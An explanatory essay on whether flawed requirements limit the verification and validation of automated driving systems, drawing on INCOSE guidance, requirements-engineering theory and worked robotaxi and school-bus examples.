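# Does requirement quality limit the validation of an automated driving system?

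## What is checked against what: needs, requirements, verification and validation

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole task of driving a vehicle within set conditions. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which provides the field's usual vocabulary, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Only systems at Levels 3 to 5 count as ADSs, because only they do all of the driving on a sustained basis. Adaptive cruise control is Level 1, so a driver who uses it is still driving, even if they stop watching the road.

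Below Level 5, an ADS works only within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its developers designed it for. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a vocabulary entry from the British standards body BSI, gives as examples limits of environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. A robotaxi's ODD might include mapped city streets by day and night but exclude snow. Private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

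In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems (ADS). *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that manufacturers must show through simulation, track tests and road trials that an ADS poses no unreasonable risk, and that the ADS must drive at least as well as a competent human. The rules do not yet bind the countries in the UN's 1958 vehicle agreement. The regulation counts as adopted there unless more than a fifth of those countries object within six months of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026).

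Before anyone can show that a system does what it should, someone must decide what it should do. Engineers do this largely in written requirements, from which they then derive tests. An ADS can pass every test and still fail to meet the needs of the people it is supposed to serve, because the requirements were wrong, incomplete or badly worded. IEEE's overview *System Verification And Validation* makes the same point about systems in general and attributes the problem to the imperfect process of deriving requirements from needs.

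### From a real need to a built system

An invented example helps to keep the links of the chain apart: a robotaxi sets down a passenger at the end of a trip.

A *real need* is an outcome that somebody needs, whether or not anyone has written it down. The passenger needs to reach a particular door without danger or a long walk. A cyclist on the same street needs to get past without swerving into traffic. Both are stakeholders, which means anyone who has an interest in the system or is affected by it, including people outside the vehicle.

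A *stated need* is the written and agreed version of a need. The *Guide to Writing Requirements* (2023), from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), recommends naming the stakeholders and then saying what they need the system to do. For example, the robotaxi team might write that passengers need the ADS to drop them off within two minutes' walk of their destination.

A *requirement* is a statement of what the system must do or be, usually with the word "shall". Engineers derive it from the needs. Here it might read, "When the trip ends, the ADS shall stop the vehicle within 50 metres of the requested destination." The subject has changed from the passengers to the system, and the walk has become a distance that a test engineer can measure. INCOSE warns that changing the subject of the sentence is no substitute for working out what the system must do, under which conditions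 and how well, so that users can do what the need describes.

The last link is the *built system*. On the test track, the car stops 40 metres from every destination and passes. On one real street, it also stops 40 metres from the passenger's door, but on the far side of a fenced railway line, and the nearest footbridge is ten minutes away.

The fault lies between the requirement and the stated need, because fifty metres in a straight line was a poor substitute for a two-minute walk. Suppose the team rewrites the requirement in terms of walking distance. The car now stops right outside the door, in the cycle lane, and a cyclist swerves into the traffic. This time the car has met both the requirement and the stated need, so the fault lies between the stated needs and what people really need.

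A careful reader can find the fifty-metre mistake by comparing the requirement with the need, but finding the missing cyclist takes different work because neither text mentions the cyclist.

Better grammar would not have helped in either case. The fifty-metre sentence has a clear subject, an explicit condition and a measurable limit, so it is a decent example of a *well-formed requirement*, one that follows the rules of wording and structure. INCOSE states explicitly that a well-formed requirement can still address the wrong need or contain the wrong values.

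### Four checks with confusing names

Engineers use "verification" and "validation" for checks on requirement statements and for checks on finished systems, so the two terms cover four different checks. INCOSE points out that people often mistakenly say "verifying requirements" when they mean testing whether the system satisfies them, which is system verification.

| Check | What the checker examines | Standard of comparison | Who usually does it | In the robotaxi example |
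|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement verification | The form of the requirement statement | Rules for well-formed statements | The project team, often with software | Does the sentence have a subject, a condition and a measurable limit? |
| Requirement validation | The meaning of the requirement statement | The intent of the need it came from | The project team, with stakeholders who confirm it | Does "within 50 metres" amount to a two-minute walk? |
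| System verification | The built system | The requirements | The developer's engineers and testers | Does the car stop within 50 metres? |
| System validation | The built system in its real setting | The stated needs | The developer, with intended users; a customer or regulator judges the evidence | Can passengers walk to the door in two minutes? |

Requirement verification is the most mechanical of these. *Performing Verification and Validation in a Model-Based Environment* (Mulholland, Bentley and Williams, 2025) describes a modelling tool that does much of it with automatic rules. One rule searches the text of each need and requirement for the word "any" and displays an error if it finds it. This is useful because "any" is often vague, but such a rule cannot catch a problem like the railway line.

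For requirement validation, Mulholland and colleagues instead attach records showing that the stakeholders agree. These records are decent evidence that the people who signed them accepted the requirement as a fair version of their need. They are weaker evidence that any of the signers pictured the street with the railway, and no evidence about people who weren't asked. INCOSE considered requirement validation beyond the language-processing tools of 2023 and left it to the project team.

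System verification and system validation can look alike, since both may involve the same car on the same street, but engineers judge the results against different standards. The summary sheet for INCOSE's *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023) pairs verification with the question "Did we build it right?" and validation with "Did we build the right thing?" A further question, for systems already in service, is whether the operator still has the right system. This question suits an ADS because streets and traffic change after launch, and the new UN rules likewise require manufacturers to keep monitoring performance on the road.

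According to *System Validation*, an entry in the systems engineering reference work SEBoK, validation runs alongside development and may begin with the stakeholders' expressed needs, before there is a car to drive.

Organisations sometimes lose the distinction between system verification and system validation. INCOSE describes a common problem in which they put needs and requirements into one document and phrase them all with "shall", so nobody can tell which statements the system should be validated against. If the robotaxi team did this, the fifty-metre requirement would also serve as the need. System validation would then repeat system verification and miss the problem of the passenger behind the fence.

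### What a successful validation speaks to

System validation puts the real system in front of real users, but its definitions limit the check to an agreed set of needs. INCOSE has engineers validate a system against the Integrated Set of Needs, which stakeholders have agreed and the project has baselined, meaning fixed as an official version that changes only through a controlled procedure. The definition that Mulholland and colleagues take from INCOSE's longer manual describes a system that meets its intended purpose, in its operational environment, in the hands of its intended users, but adds the qualification "as defined by its set of needs". NASA's engineering handbook likewise lists "baselined stakeholder expectations" among the inputs to validation.

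So a successful validation shows that the system meets the stated needs. It shows that the system meets the real needs only so far as the stated needs capture them, which is why the robotaxi that blocks the cycle lane passes validation.

This arrangement is reasonable because a developer cannot build to a standard that keeps changing, and a customer cannot fairly reject a system for missing a need that nobody mentioned. But it gives the word "correct" a special meaning. INCOSE defines a "correct" requirement as an accurate representation of the need or other source behind it, and a "correct" need as an accurate representation of the concept or source behind that need. Needs and requirements can therefore all be correct in this sense even if the original concept or source is wrong.

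The starting point depends a good deal on who defines the needs. According to INCOSE, the needs belong to the customer, who owns the problem and pays for the system, and suppliers and developers have no right to define them. Users, operators and other key stakeholders help draw them up. These roles are fairly clear for a bridge or a radar. A robotaxi company, though, may be developer, operator and customer at once, and the cyclists who share the road with its vehicles have neither paid for the system nor signed any agreement.

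Systems engineers know about this gap, and they also validate the needs themselves. Mulholland and colleagues describe this as confirming that the needs convey the intent of the agreed concepts, the constraints and the "stakeholder real-world expectations" behind them. That check could have caught the cyclist's unstated need, if somebody had thought to find out what cyclists expect. A validation trial may also reveal an unstated need by luck, if an observer sees the swerve and reports it. The team then learns something valuable, but the car still passes by the agreed standard.

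Regulators close part of the gap by adding needs on behalf of everyone else on the road, whoever the customer is. One such need is that an ADS must drive at least as well as a competent human. But this is still a stated need, and someone has to decide what a competent driver would do about the cycle lane.

### Wrong specification or weak technology

Failures on the road can have causes other than flawed requirements. The car-safety standard ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise even though no part has broken and the software runs as written, and it separates two causes. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) explains both with driving examples.

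An *insufficiency of specification* is a specification whose gaps or errors can contribute to hazardous behaviour. For example, it may set a braking level too weak for the situation or a detection range that does not suit the ODD. A *performance insufficiency* is a technical limitation that can contribute to hazardous behaviour even when the specification is right. For example, an object detector may miss too many obstacles.

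Either can have no effect until particular conditions trigger it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima mention bad weather and an unusual-looking object as conditions that can lead to a missed obstacle.

Both terms concern hazards only. Leaving a passenger ten minutes from home is a flaw in the requirements, but it is an insufficiency of specification only if it can put someone in danger. Blocking the cycle lane would qualify more easily. Distinguishing the two terms also helps avoid blaming the documents for every problem. A team can correct a badly chosen detection range on paper and then build to the new figure, but a detector that misses pedestrians in the rain needs better technology or a narrower ODD.

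### Two questions and four positions

Whether requirement quality limits validation is easier to discuss as two questions.

Flawed requirements make verification less informative, but it still has value. A pass shows that the system does what the requirements describe, which is very useful if most of them are right. It cannot show whether they are right. For example, the robotaxi's perfect record at stopping within 50 metres was no evidence about the walk to the door.

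Flawed requirements can also weaken validation, even though validation checks the system against the needs. A trial with passengers would expose the fifty-metre mistake only if somebody ran it on a street with a railway line. If the team chose its test streets with the same requirement in mind, considering only straight-line distance, the trial could also miss the mistake. If the stated needs are themselves wrong, validation against them will be flawed regardless of the quality of the requirements.

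There are four positions on these questions, some of them compatible. Some hold that requirements limit what verification can show, because a test derived from a requirement cannot reveal that the requirement is wrong. Others hold that a team can remove much of this limitation before it builds anything, through disciplined writing and analysis of the kind INCOSE recommends. A third group doubts that any written requirements, however careful, can cover everything that happens on open roads. A fourth would validate an ADS by its results on the road, for instance by comparing its crash rate with that of human drivers, and does not think this requires complete requirements.

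## The case that requirements set the limit

If a requirement is wrong, passing a test derived from it many times is no more help than passing it once. Engineers who think that requirements set the limit conclude that what a team can learn about people's needs from such tests depends on how well the requirements capture those needs, which the tests don't check.

The argument is older than automated driving. Its best-known version comes from software engineering in the 1990s, and a theory from 2025 puts it into formal logic.

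### Facts about the world that the tests take for granted

*Four dark corners of requirements engineering*, published in January 1997 by the computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, separates the *machine*, the computer system to be built, from the *environment*, the part of the world that the project is about. Zave has since summed up the environment's place in requirements with the words "it is the only thing". A customer wants people on the street to stay unhurt, and has no use for a brake controller in itself.

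Zave and Jackson sort statements by how they relate to the machine and the environment. *Domain knowledge* (K) describes what the environment is like whether or not anyone builds the machine. A *requirement* (R) describes what the customer wants the environment to be like because of the machine. A *specification* (S) describes what the machine must do, in terms an engineer can build from directly. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a page for students, summarizes these definitions.

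Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, places requirements in the environment and expects a specification to contain everything the implementer has to know about the environment. Jackson's "requirement" is therefore close to what INCOSE calls a need, and his "specification" is close to an INCOSE requirement, which is written with "shall".

The requirement R must be provable from the domain knowledge K and the specification S together, which is written K, S ⊢ R. This proof is one of five conditions that Zave and Jackson set for finishing the work on requirements, all quoted in full in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (Jureta, 2015). Another condition is a proof that K and S do not contradict each other. Without it, the first proof would show nothing, because any requirement can be proved from a contradiction. S also may not refer to the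 future or constrain the environment, so it cannot, for example, require pedestrians to wait.

The other two conditions are informal checks. Somebody has to confirm that R expresses "all the customer's desires" for the project and that every statement in K is true. The proof that connects the parts of the scheme starts from these human judgements.

A braking example shows what happens when a statement in K is false. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h must not hit someone who steps out 30 metres ahead. The specification reads, "The ADS shall apply full braking within half a second of a person entering the vehicle's path." The domain knowledge includes the statement that full braking slows the car by 8 metres per second every second, a reasonable figure for dry asphalt. The car covers 7 metres before it brakes and another 12 while braking. It therefore stops 11 metres short of the person,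 and the proof succeeds.

If the road is covered in wet leaves, full braking slows the car at only 3 m/s². The car would then need 39 metres to stop, and it hits the person at about 27 km/h. Yet the ADS applied full braking within half a second, exactly as specified. A tester who checks the ADS against the specification, S, will record a pass on both the dry track and the leaves, because the false statement is in K.

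In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) apply the same scheme to automated braking and describe three possible repairs. Engineers can change the specification, for instance by making the car drive more slowly. They can state the requirement more precisely. Or they can revise the domain knowledge to exclude the conditions in which the proof fails, here by removing slippery roads from the ODD. The last repair makes the proof valid again, but it protects people only if the car actually stays off slippery roads.

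Bennaceur and colleagues also tested a braking system in CARLA, a driving simulator. Its pedestrian detector was YOLOv5, an image-recognition model trained on a general collection of photographs. When they kept the weather and the contrast of the clothing fixed and compared adults with children, the system consistently failed to detect the children with enough confidence to brake, while its detection of adults was fairly stable. In moderate fog, it missed the children every time and sometimes detected the adults late. A team that had tested only adults in clear weather would have greatly overestimated the system's performance.

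This supports the position less than it appears to. The requirement that the vehicle avoid hitting pedestrians was sound. Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians cut the collision rate in the failing scenarios from 100% to zero in normal weather, without changing the requirement. In ISO 21448 terms, the problem with child pedestrians was mostly a performance insufficiency. The fog supports the position better, because the proof relied on pedestrians being visible and nobody had specified how much fog was compatible with that.

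The search for failures was limited to scenarios that software assembled from a written grammar of possible people, conditions and behaviours. It found the problem with children because the grammar included children. Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim to have found every failure. They count a failure against the requirement only if it happens within the agreed operating conditions, so whoever sets those conditions also decides which failures count.

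### When a passed test supports the need

In *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation*, Kannan and Salado (2025) consider an engineer who runs a test and comes to believe that the system meets a requirement. They ask when this also entitles the engineer to believe that the system meets the needs. They use dynamic epistemic logic, which describes how events such as tests change what someone knows and believes. Unlike knowledge, a belief in this logic can be false. The engineer knows the test result but only believes what it implies about the requirement.

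In their notation, G stands for the real needs, or *goals*, N for the stated needs and Θ for the requirements. A set of requirements is *valid* if it is both sufficient and necessary for the needs. It is sufficient if believing that the system meets all the requirements entails believing that it meets all the needs (B(Θ) ⊨ B(N)). It is necessary if someone who does not believe that the system meets the requirements cannot believe that it meets the needs (¬B(Θ) ⊨ ¬B(N)). The stated needs are valid for the goals if they meet the same two conditions.

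Both conditions depend on the "implementation path", the way a team has chosen to solve the problem. For example, a requirement about where to stop at the kerb is necessary only once the team has decided to drop passengers off at the kerb.

Theorem 43 shows that if a requirement and its test are both valid, passing the test supports the belief that the needs are met, as well as the requirement. The proof has two steps. The test evidence entails belief that the requirement is met, and that belief entails belief that the needs are met. Suppose the robotaxi's requirement is to stop wherever the walk to the door takes at most two minutes. If the requirement and its test are valid, a pass is also a reason to think that the passenger's need is met.

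That chain relies only on the requirement being sufficient for the need, as Theorem 45 confirms. A requirement to stop within ten metres of the door, measured along the pavement, is stricter than the need, because a car 100 metres away could also satisfy the passenger. The strict requirement may cost the company money, but passing it is just as good a reason to believe the walk is short.

When a requirement is not sufficient for the need, passing a test of it does not support belief that the system meets the need. Theorem 46 shows this for a requirement that is necessary but not sufficient, such as yielding to pedestrians at marked crosswalks when the need is to avoid hitting pedestrians anywhere. Failing that test still matters a great deal, since a car that hits people at crosswalks does not meet the need. Theorem 44 gives the same negative result for a requirement that is neither necessary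 nor sufficient, an extreme example being one about the colour of the door handles.

In their proofs of these two negative theorems, Kannan and Salado argue that the test supports the requirement, but the requirement does not entail the needs, so the test does not support the needs. This conclusion does not follow from those premises alone, because a test can reveal more than whether its requirement is met. An engineer checking the 50-metre rule may also see the passenger reach the door in one minute.

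The proofs work, but they rely on further clauses in the definitions of valid tests and valid test criteria. Under those clauses, an engineer who lacks the test evidence cannot believe that the system meets the requirement. Having the evidence and believing that the system meets the requirement then entail each other, so the evidence cannot support anything that the requirement does not. The theorems hold for a bare record of passes and failures, but they have less force for an engineer who watches the tests closely.

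Theorem 44 also covers relevant requirements. The 50-metre rule is not sufficient for a two-minute walk, because of the railway line, and it is not necessary, because a car 120 metres away on an open pavement would do. Yet on most streets, a car that stops within 50 metres has met the passenger's need. Entailment is all or nothing, so it cannot express that the rule works on most streets. Kannan and Salado leave partial evidence for future work.

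As a rough illustration, suppose the team is 99.9% confident that the car meets its requirements, and 90% confident that meeting them is enough to meet the needs. It can be at least 89.9% confident that the car meets the needs. If the team tests until it is 99.99% confident about the requirements, that minimum rises only to 89.99%. If it instead spends some time studying passengers and maps, and becomes 95% confident that the requirements are sufficient, the minimum rises to 94.9%.

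Kannan and Salado similarly write that verification can serve as validation if engineers believe that they derived the requirements correctly from the needs. But that belief can be mistaken. A team that wrongly assumes 50 metres always means a short walk will take every passed test as evidence that it is meeting passengers' needs, and its test results won't reveal the error.

### Meeting the stated needs and missing the real ones

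The same problem comes up between the stated needs and the real ones. Kannan and Salado call a system *proxy-valid* if the evidence gives enough confidence that it meets all the stated needs, and *valid* if its outcomes satisfy every goal. The robotaxi that stops in the cycle lane is proxy-valid if no stated need mentions cyclists, but it is not valid. Engineers who report that they have validated a system in INCOSE's sense are reporting that it is proxy-valid.

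The formal statement of Theorem 42 is only that *some* system meets every need and fails a goal. The theorem's wording is stronger, saying that a proxy-valid system cannot be valid if the needs are invalid. This is false, because a different system could meet the same needs and also keep out of the cycle lane, by luck or because its designers were thoughtful.

Even the formal statement is too strong. Needs are invalid if either sufficiency or necessity fails. Suppose the company writes down everything that passengers and other road users really need, and then adds free coffee. Its needs are now invalid, because people could get everything they need without the coffee. But any system that meets the whole list also meets every goal, so the failing system required by the theorem does not exist. Kannan and Salado begin their proof by allowing either condition to fail, but then proceed as if sufficiency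 had failed.

If the stated needs are not sufficient for the real needs, a system can meet all of the stated needs and still fail a real one. The case for a limit requires only this narrower claim, and it is stronger without the overstatement.

The case is also stronger without Theorem 6, under which any requirements count as valid when the needs contradict one another. The proof relies on the rule that anything follows from a contradiction, so belief in contradictory needs entails belief in any requirement. But for requirements to be sufficient, the needs must follow from the requirements, and no consistent set of requirements can entail needs that contradict one another.

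### The pedestrians outside the crosswalk

The crosswalk requirement is a good case for putting numbers on the limit. Suppose that 92% of an invented robotaxi's encounters with pedestrians happen at marked crosswalks, and that its only requirement about pedestrians covers those. In tests, the car handles 99.9% of crosswalk encounters without a collision or a near miss. Nobody has measured how often it succeeds in the other 8%, so call that rate q. Its success rate over all encounters is:

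0.92 × 0.999 + 0.08q

The total is 91.9% if q is 0 and 99.9% if q is 1, so raising q from 0 to 1 cuts failures from 8.1% to 0.1%.

| Success rate away from crosswalks (q) | Success rate over all encounters | Failures per 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.9% | 8,092 |
| 90% | 99.1% | 892 |
| 99% | 99.8% | 172 |
| 100% | 99.9% | 92 |

More crosswalk tests do not narrow this range. If the team has seen 10 failures in 10,000 crosswalk tests, the true failure rate there probably lies between 0.05% and 0.18%. With 1,000 failures in a million tests, the estimate narrows to between about 0.094% and 0.106%, but the uncertainty due to q is still eight percentage points wide. A car that never failed at crosswalks would still need to succeed in 98.75% of the other encounters to reach 99.9% overall.

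A good record at crosswalks probably counts for something elsewhere, because the car uses the same cameras and brakes everywhere. But this inference assumes that people who cross elsewhere look and move enough like people at crosswalks for the car to treat them equally well. That is a statement about the world, so it belongs in K, and no crosswalk test can check it. It may well be false for somebody who steps out between parked cars at night. The 92% is also a statement about the world, and it could change with the neighbourhood or the hour. Crossings away from crosswalks are a realistic concern, since the pedestrian killed by a test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 was making one.

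Once a team notices the gap, it can reduce it with few tests. If the team ran 300 representative encounters away from crosswalks and the car handled all of them, the team could be 95% confident that q is at least 99%. It would learn more about pedestrian safety from those 300 tests than from another million at crosswalks. So the limit applies to tests that engineers derive from the requirements, and much less to testing in general. Defenders of the position would answer that someone first has to think of the people outside the crosswalk, and that a team that has done so can simply write the missing requirement.

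### Prerequisites and safety arguments for automated vehicles

Specialists in autonomous systems often start from the premise that a system can't be verified without good requirements. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari et al., 2024) calls precise, consistent and complete requirements "a necessary prerequisite" for verifying an autonomous system. The paper presents the consensus of a working group in the IEEE's robotics society, with members from industry, universities and government.

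They also explain why such requirements are hard to write. People expect a human driver to do what is reasonable, and they recognise it in most situations, but it is very difficult to express as a set of requirements. An autonomous vehicle has to deal with bystanders and regulators as well as its users, and they bring ethical and legal expectations that engineers have little practice in specifying.

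The gap between requirements and needs remains even when a requirement is clear and numerical. Leahy and colleagues give the example of fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. To test this directly, a company would have to run unverified vehicles on public roads for a long time. For conventional systems, engineers instead work out how reliable the sensors, actuators and control system must be for the whole system to meet the target. They can then test each part, but the test results are evidence about the accident rate only if the engineers correctly worked out how the parts' reliabilities combine. Leahy and colleagues say that how to check this for autonomous systems is still a research question.

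Taken literally, their prerequisite would make verification impossible. They write that real environments contain "unknown unknowns" that nobody anticipates at design time. If so, no ADS will ever have complete requirements. A more workable reading is that a team can verify a system against incomplete requirements, as long as the team claims nothing about situations the requirements leave out. The paper presents expert opinion and contains no experiments, so it is better evidence of what specialists believe than of how large the limit is in practice.

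Before a company puts automated vehicles on the road, it also has to argue that its tests show the vehicles are safe. This safety argument consists of a top claim, the smaller claims that support it, and the evidence for each. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) propose a life cycle for these arguments, from a general template, through many revisions during development, to upkeep after launch. In their experience, much of the car industry leaves the argument until everything else is finished. They want engineers to develop it together with the vehicle, because an argument written at the end tends to fit whatever evidence already exists.

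The paper's title describes the life cycle as "requirement-based", which could mislead. The requirements are six rules for the process of arguing, for example that it must include ways to update the argument after deployment. They do not cover how the vehicle drives, so the proposal does not show, and is not meant to show, that tests of driving requirements are enough.

Loba and colleagues give a more relevant worked example, in which automated trucks drive between logistics centres and their ODD excludes heavy snowfall. The top claim is that a truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. In the template, two smaller claims support it: that the truck correctly classifies conditions such as road type and snowfall, and that it recognises from them when it has left the ODD. Even with excellent evidence for both, the truck could drive on through the snow, because neither claim covers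 what it does next. Loba and colleagues add the missing claim, that recognising the exit makes the truck carry out a risk-reducing manoeuvre, such as stopping. Like the crosswalk requirement, the two original claims were necessary but not sufficient. Loba and colleagues made up the example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often real safety arguments lack such claims.

After launch, they would have engineers monitor the assumptions in the argument. For instance, a company could track how often its trucks fail to detect heavy snow. If the rate goes above a threshold, engineers look for the cause and may change the threshold, the sensors or the ODD. This is a good way to catch a statement in K that was false from the start or has stopped being true. It works best for written assumptions, since the company tracks snow detection only because the argument contains a claim about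 snow. If nobody noticed an assumption, the company has to wait for other evidence from the field, such as an incident.

### Needs that a system meets by accident

A system may also satisfy needs that nobody specified. An ADS that has learned from many hours of careful human driving might give cyclists plenty of room, even if no requirement mentions cyclists. In the crosswalk example, q might be 100%, and it would then be wrong to conclude from a missing requirement that the car lacks the corresponding ability.

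Defenders of the position can accept all of this but reply that verification gives the team no reason to believe it. Cars with a q of 100% and 0% would produce the same record in the crosswalk tests, so a regulator with only that record could not tell the safe car from the dangerous one.

The reply is convincing about verification, but there are other ways to learn how the car behaves. Someone who watches it overtake 500 cyclists has reason to believe that it gives them room, whatever the requirements document contains. Kannan and Salado allow for this kind of evidence. They describe success in the field as the ultimate test of validity, and their scheme includes a form of system validation that compares the system directly with the real need.

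Defenders could answer that the observer still had to decide how much room is enough, which is effectively a requirement. That is fair for a matter of judgement such as passing distance, but less persuasive for a collision, which an observer can recognise as a failure without consulting any document.

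## The case that disciplined requirement writing removes much of the limit

If requirements limit what tests can show, the obvious remedy is to write better requirements. Engineers who take this view can accept everything in the crosswalk example, but they regard a missing or faulty requirement as an ordinary mistake that a careful team can find and correct long before anyone builds a car.

Their most detailed rulebook is INCOSE's *Guide to Writing Requirements*, whose latest edition appears to be version 4, from July 2023. It covers engineered systems in general, and its advice comes from existing standards and its contributors' experience rather than from experiments.

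### Rules and the qualities they should produce

The guide contains 42 rules and 15 characteristics. A rule is an instruction about wording or layout, such as using the active voice (R2) or avoiding "and so on" (R9). A characteristic is a quality that the finished requirements should have. A single requirement should be necessary, appropriate to its level of detail, unambiguous, complete, singular (about only one thing), feasible, verifiable, correct, and conforming to the organisation's style. A set of requirements should be complete, consistent, feasible, comprehensible, correct, and possible to validate.

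The guide has a separate list for sets of requirements because requirements that are well written individually can still form a bad set. In one of its examples, a traffic control system must stop the cars for as long as a pedestrian needs to cross, and must also keep drivers' waiting time under a limit. Each requirement is reasonable, but INCOSE asks what happens if crossing takes longer than drivers may wait.

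A set of requirements can also have gaps. The systems engineer Ronald Carson has proposed that a set is correct and complete if every requirement in it is correct. INCOSE reports the proposal but disagrees, because every requirement can be correct while another is missing. The robotaxi whose only pedestrian requirement covers marked crosswalks is an example.

The summary sheet for the guide (INCOSE, 2023) includes a matrix that links each rule to the characteristics it supports. The rule on consistent terms and units (R36) supports seven of them, while the rule against prescribing a solution (R31) supports only one. Most of these links are simple to explain. For example, an action requirement is complete only if it states what the system does, how well, and under what conditions. Separate rules cover the performance and the conditions, and a requirement that follows both gives a tester a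 situation to stage and a pass criterion.

INCOSE expects following the rules to be enough to produce a characteristic only in some cases. In most, engineers also have to analyse the problem. INCOSE does not expect anyone to apply all 42 rules at once, and organisations may tailor them. Some rules are stricter for requirements than for needs. For example, a requirement must give a range for each quantity, but in a need the range is optional.

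### Rewriting a sentence about school buses

In the United States, a school bus shows flashing red lights while children get on or off, and other drivers generally have to stop. Suppose the robotaxi team begins with this sentence:

> The vehicle should behave safely near school buses where possible.

This is a reasonable statement of the company's intentions. INCOSE accepts a word like "safe" at the business management level if engineers later break it down into something they can verify. But the statement is nearly useless as a requirement on the ADS, because the company could explain away any test result. The team starts by making the ADS the subject and changing "should" to "shall", which makes the statement binding.

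The phrase "where possible" is an escape clause, which R8 forbids. If the car drove past a bus, the developer could say that stopping had not been possible. In a contract, such a phrase can make the whole requirement optional. Once the team deletes it, a car that drives past the bus in a test has failed the requirement.

The rule on vague terms (R7) rules out "safely" and "near", and "behave" is no better, since it covers anything a car might do. The team has to decide what safe behaviour consists of here, and it chooses stopping. A tester now knows what to look for:

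> The ADS shall stop the vehicle for school buses.

Taken literally, this makes the car stop for an empty bus parked outside a depot. R27 requires writers to state the conditions in which a requirement applies, so that readers do not have to guess them:

> When a school bus on the road ahead displays flashing red lights, the ADS shall stop the vehicle.

The tester can now stage the same encounter twice, once with the lights on and once with them off. Comparing the two runs shows whether the car responds to the lights or just to large yellow vehicles.

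The sentence still allows the car to stop with its bumper against the door of the bus. R33 requires a range or limit for each quantity, because no car can stop at exactly six metres and no tester could confirm that it had. INCOSE suggests asking whether the team wants to minimise, maximise or optimise the quantity, which shows whether it needs an upper limit, a lower limit or both. Here the team wants to leave room for children, so it writes "at least 6 metres from the bus", which a tester can check with a tape measure. It sets no upper limit, because a car that correctly waited behind another car might then fail.

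R34 calls for measurable performance. Without a figure, the sentence demands a stop every single time, and no finite number of tests could establish that. INCOSE rejects absolutes such as "always" for the same reason (R26). The team settles on a rate:

> When a school bus on the road ahead displays flashing red lights, the ADS shall stop the vehicle at least 6 metres from the bus in at least 99.9% of encounters.

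About 3,000 representative encounters without a failure would give 95% confidence that the car meets this figure. The figure also lets people debate whether the requirement is strict enough, which they could not do when it said only "safely". A fleet that meets 10,000 such buses a week could comply while failing to stop properly for ten of them every week, which parents may well find unacceptable.

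The team has not yet said how long the car must wait. Its first draft is "until the children have gone", and "until" is on the list of words that leave the timing open (R35). The team also needs a separate sentence, because each requirement should express a single thought (R18):

> While the school bus displays flashing red lights, the ADS shall keep the vehicle stationary.

To test this, somebody can leave the lights flashing for five seconds or for five minutes and see whether the car moves.

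A real project would also have to define "school bus" in its glossary, since it is unclear whether a hired minibus counts, and "encounter", perhaps to exclude a bus whose lights come on when the car is already beside it. But the new sentences already allow several useful tests, while the original allowed none.

However, the rules only required the team to specify a distance and a rate. Someone still had to choose the values, six metres and 99.9%.

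### Ten seconds at the bus stop

Suppose a different engineer had replaced "until the children have gone" with a time:

> When the vehicle has been stationary for 10 seconds at a school bus, the ADS shall resume the trip within 1 second.

This requirement is well formed. It has an explicit condition, one action and a measurable limit, with no vague words or escape clauses. It may follow R35 more closely than the version about the lights, because INCOSE asks for specific timing in place of words like "until". It is also easy to test, and the car would pass a thousand times in a row by stopping, waiting ten seconds and moving off 0.4 seconds later.

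The need behind the requirement is that children can cross the road to and from the bus without a vehicle driving into their path. Suppose the first child steps into the road just as the car stops, the others follow every 5 seconds, and each takes 6 seconds to cross. The first child is clear after 6 seconds and the second after 11. The car therefore moves off while the second child is still in the road and a third is just starting to cross.

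Even experts in requirements can make this kind of mistake. In one of the guide's improved examples, the traffic control system stops the cars for the average time a pedestrian takes to cross. Unless the glossary gives "average" an unusual meaning, slower pedestrians will still be on the road when the cars start moving. The example is meant to show how to avoid prescribing a solution, and it does that well, but its content has much the same flaw as the ten seconds.

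INCOSE does catch the problem in another example, a requirement that a pumping station keep water flowing for at least 30 minutes. It asks whether the customer really wants water for as long as the station is in operation, which could be hours or days.

A precise number can also be too strict. One example requirement limits arsenic in drinking water to 1 part per trillion, when the legal limit in the United States is 10 parts per billion, or 10,000 times as much. INCOSE objects that measuring such a low concentration may be impossible with current technology or too expensive. A reader has to know the legal limit and something about measuring arsenic to see the mistake.

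In the guide, INCOSE describes defining requirements as "not an exercise in writing, but an exercise in engineering". It considers the analysis behind a requirement as important as the wording, and neither sufficient without the other.

It also explains why a mistake in content matters so much. Once a team has checked and approved its requirements, it verifies the design and the finished system against them. The ten-second wait then becomes the standard, so a careful software engineer who made the car wait for the last child would officially have introduced a defect.

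Still, good wording helps people find mistakes in content. A school-bus driver would have nothing to object to in a requirement that the vehicle behave safely near school buses, but would probably object immediately to the ten-second wait. Vague wording hides such mistakes because readers can each assume it means what they want. Wording therefore matters even if, as INCOSE thinks, it is only half the work. But it helps reveal mistakes only if someone who knows about school buses reads the requirement.

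### Catching the mistake before a test does

The guide leaves the discovery and analysis of needs to other publications, mainly the *INCOSE Needs and Requirements Manual* (Wheatcraft, Ryan and Katz, 2025). It does describe what these activities should achieve, and the ten-second wait is a useful test of how well they would work.

Engineers analyse needs before they write requirements. They identify the stakeholders, work out how each will interact with the system, and turn the results into an agreed set of needs. INCOSE warns that a first analysis may cover only the desired behaviour in expected conditions, so it calls for a further round that considers what could go wrong, how people might misuse the system, and how events could lead to a loss.

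For the robotaxi, this round might cover cases where six children get off instead of one, a child runs back for a dropped glove, or the bus driver forgets to switch on the lights. Engineers should also write down expectations that people hold but have not voiced. For example, few parents would think to tell a robotaxi company that its cars should wait for all the children, not just the first.

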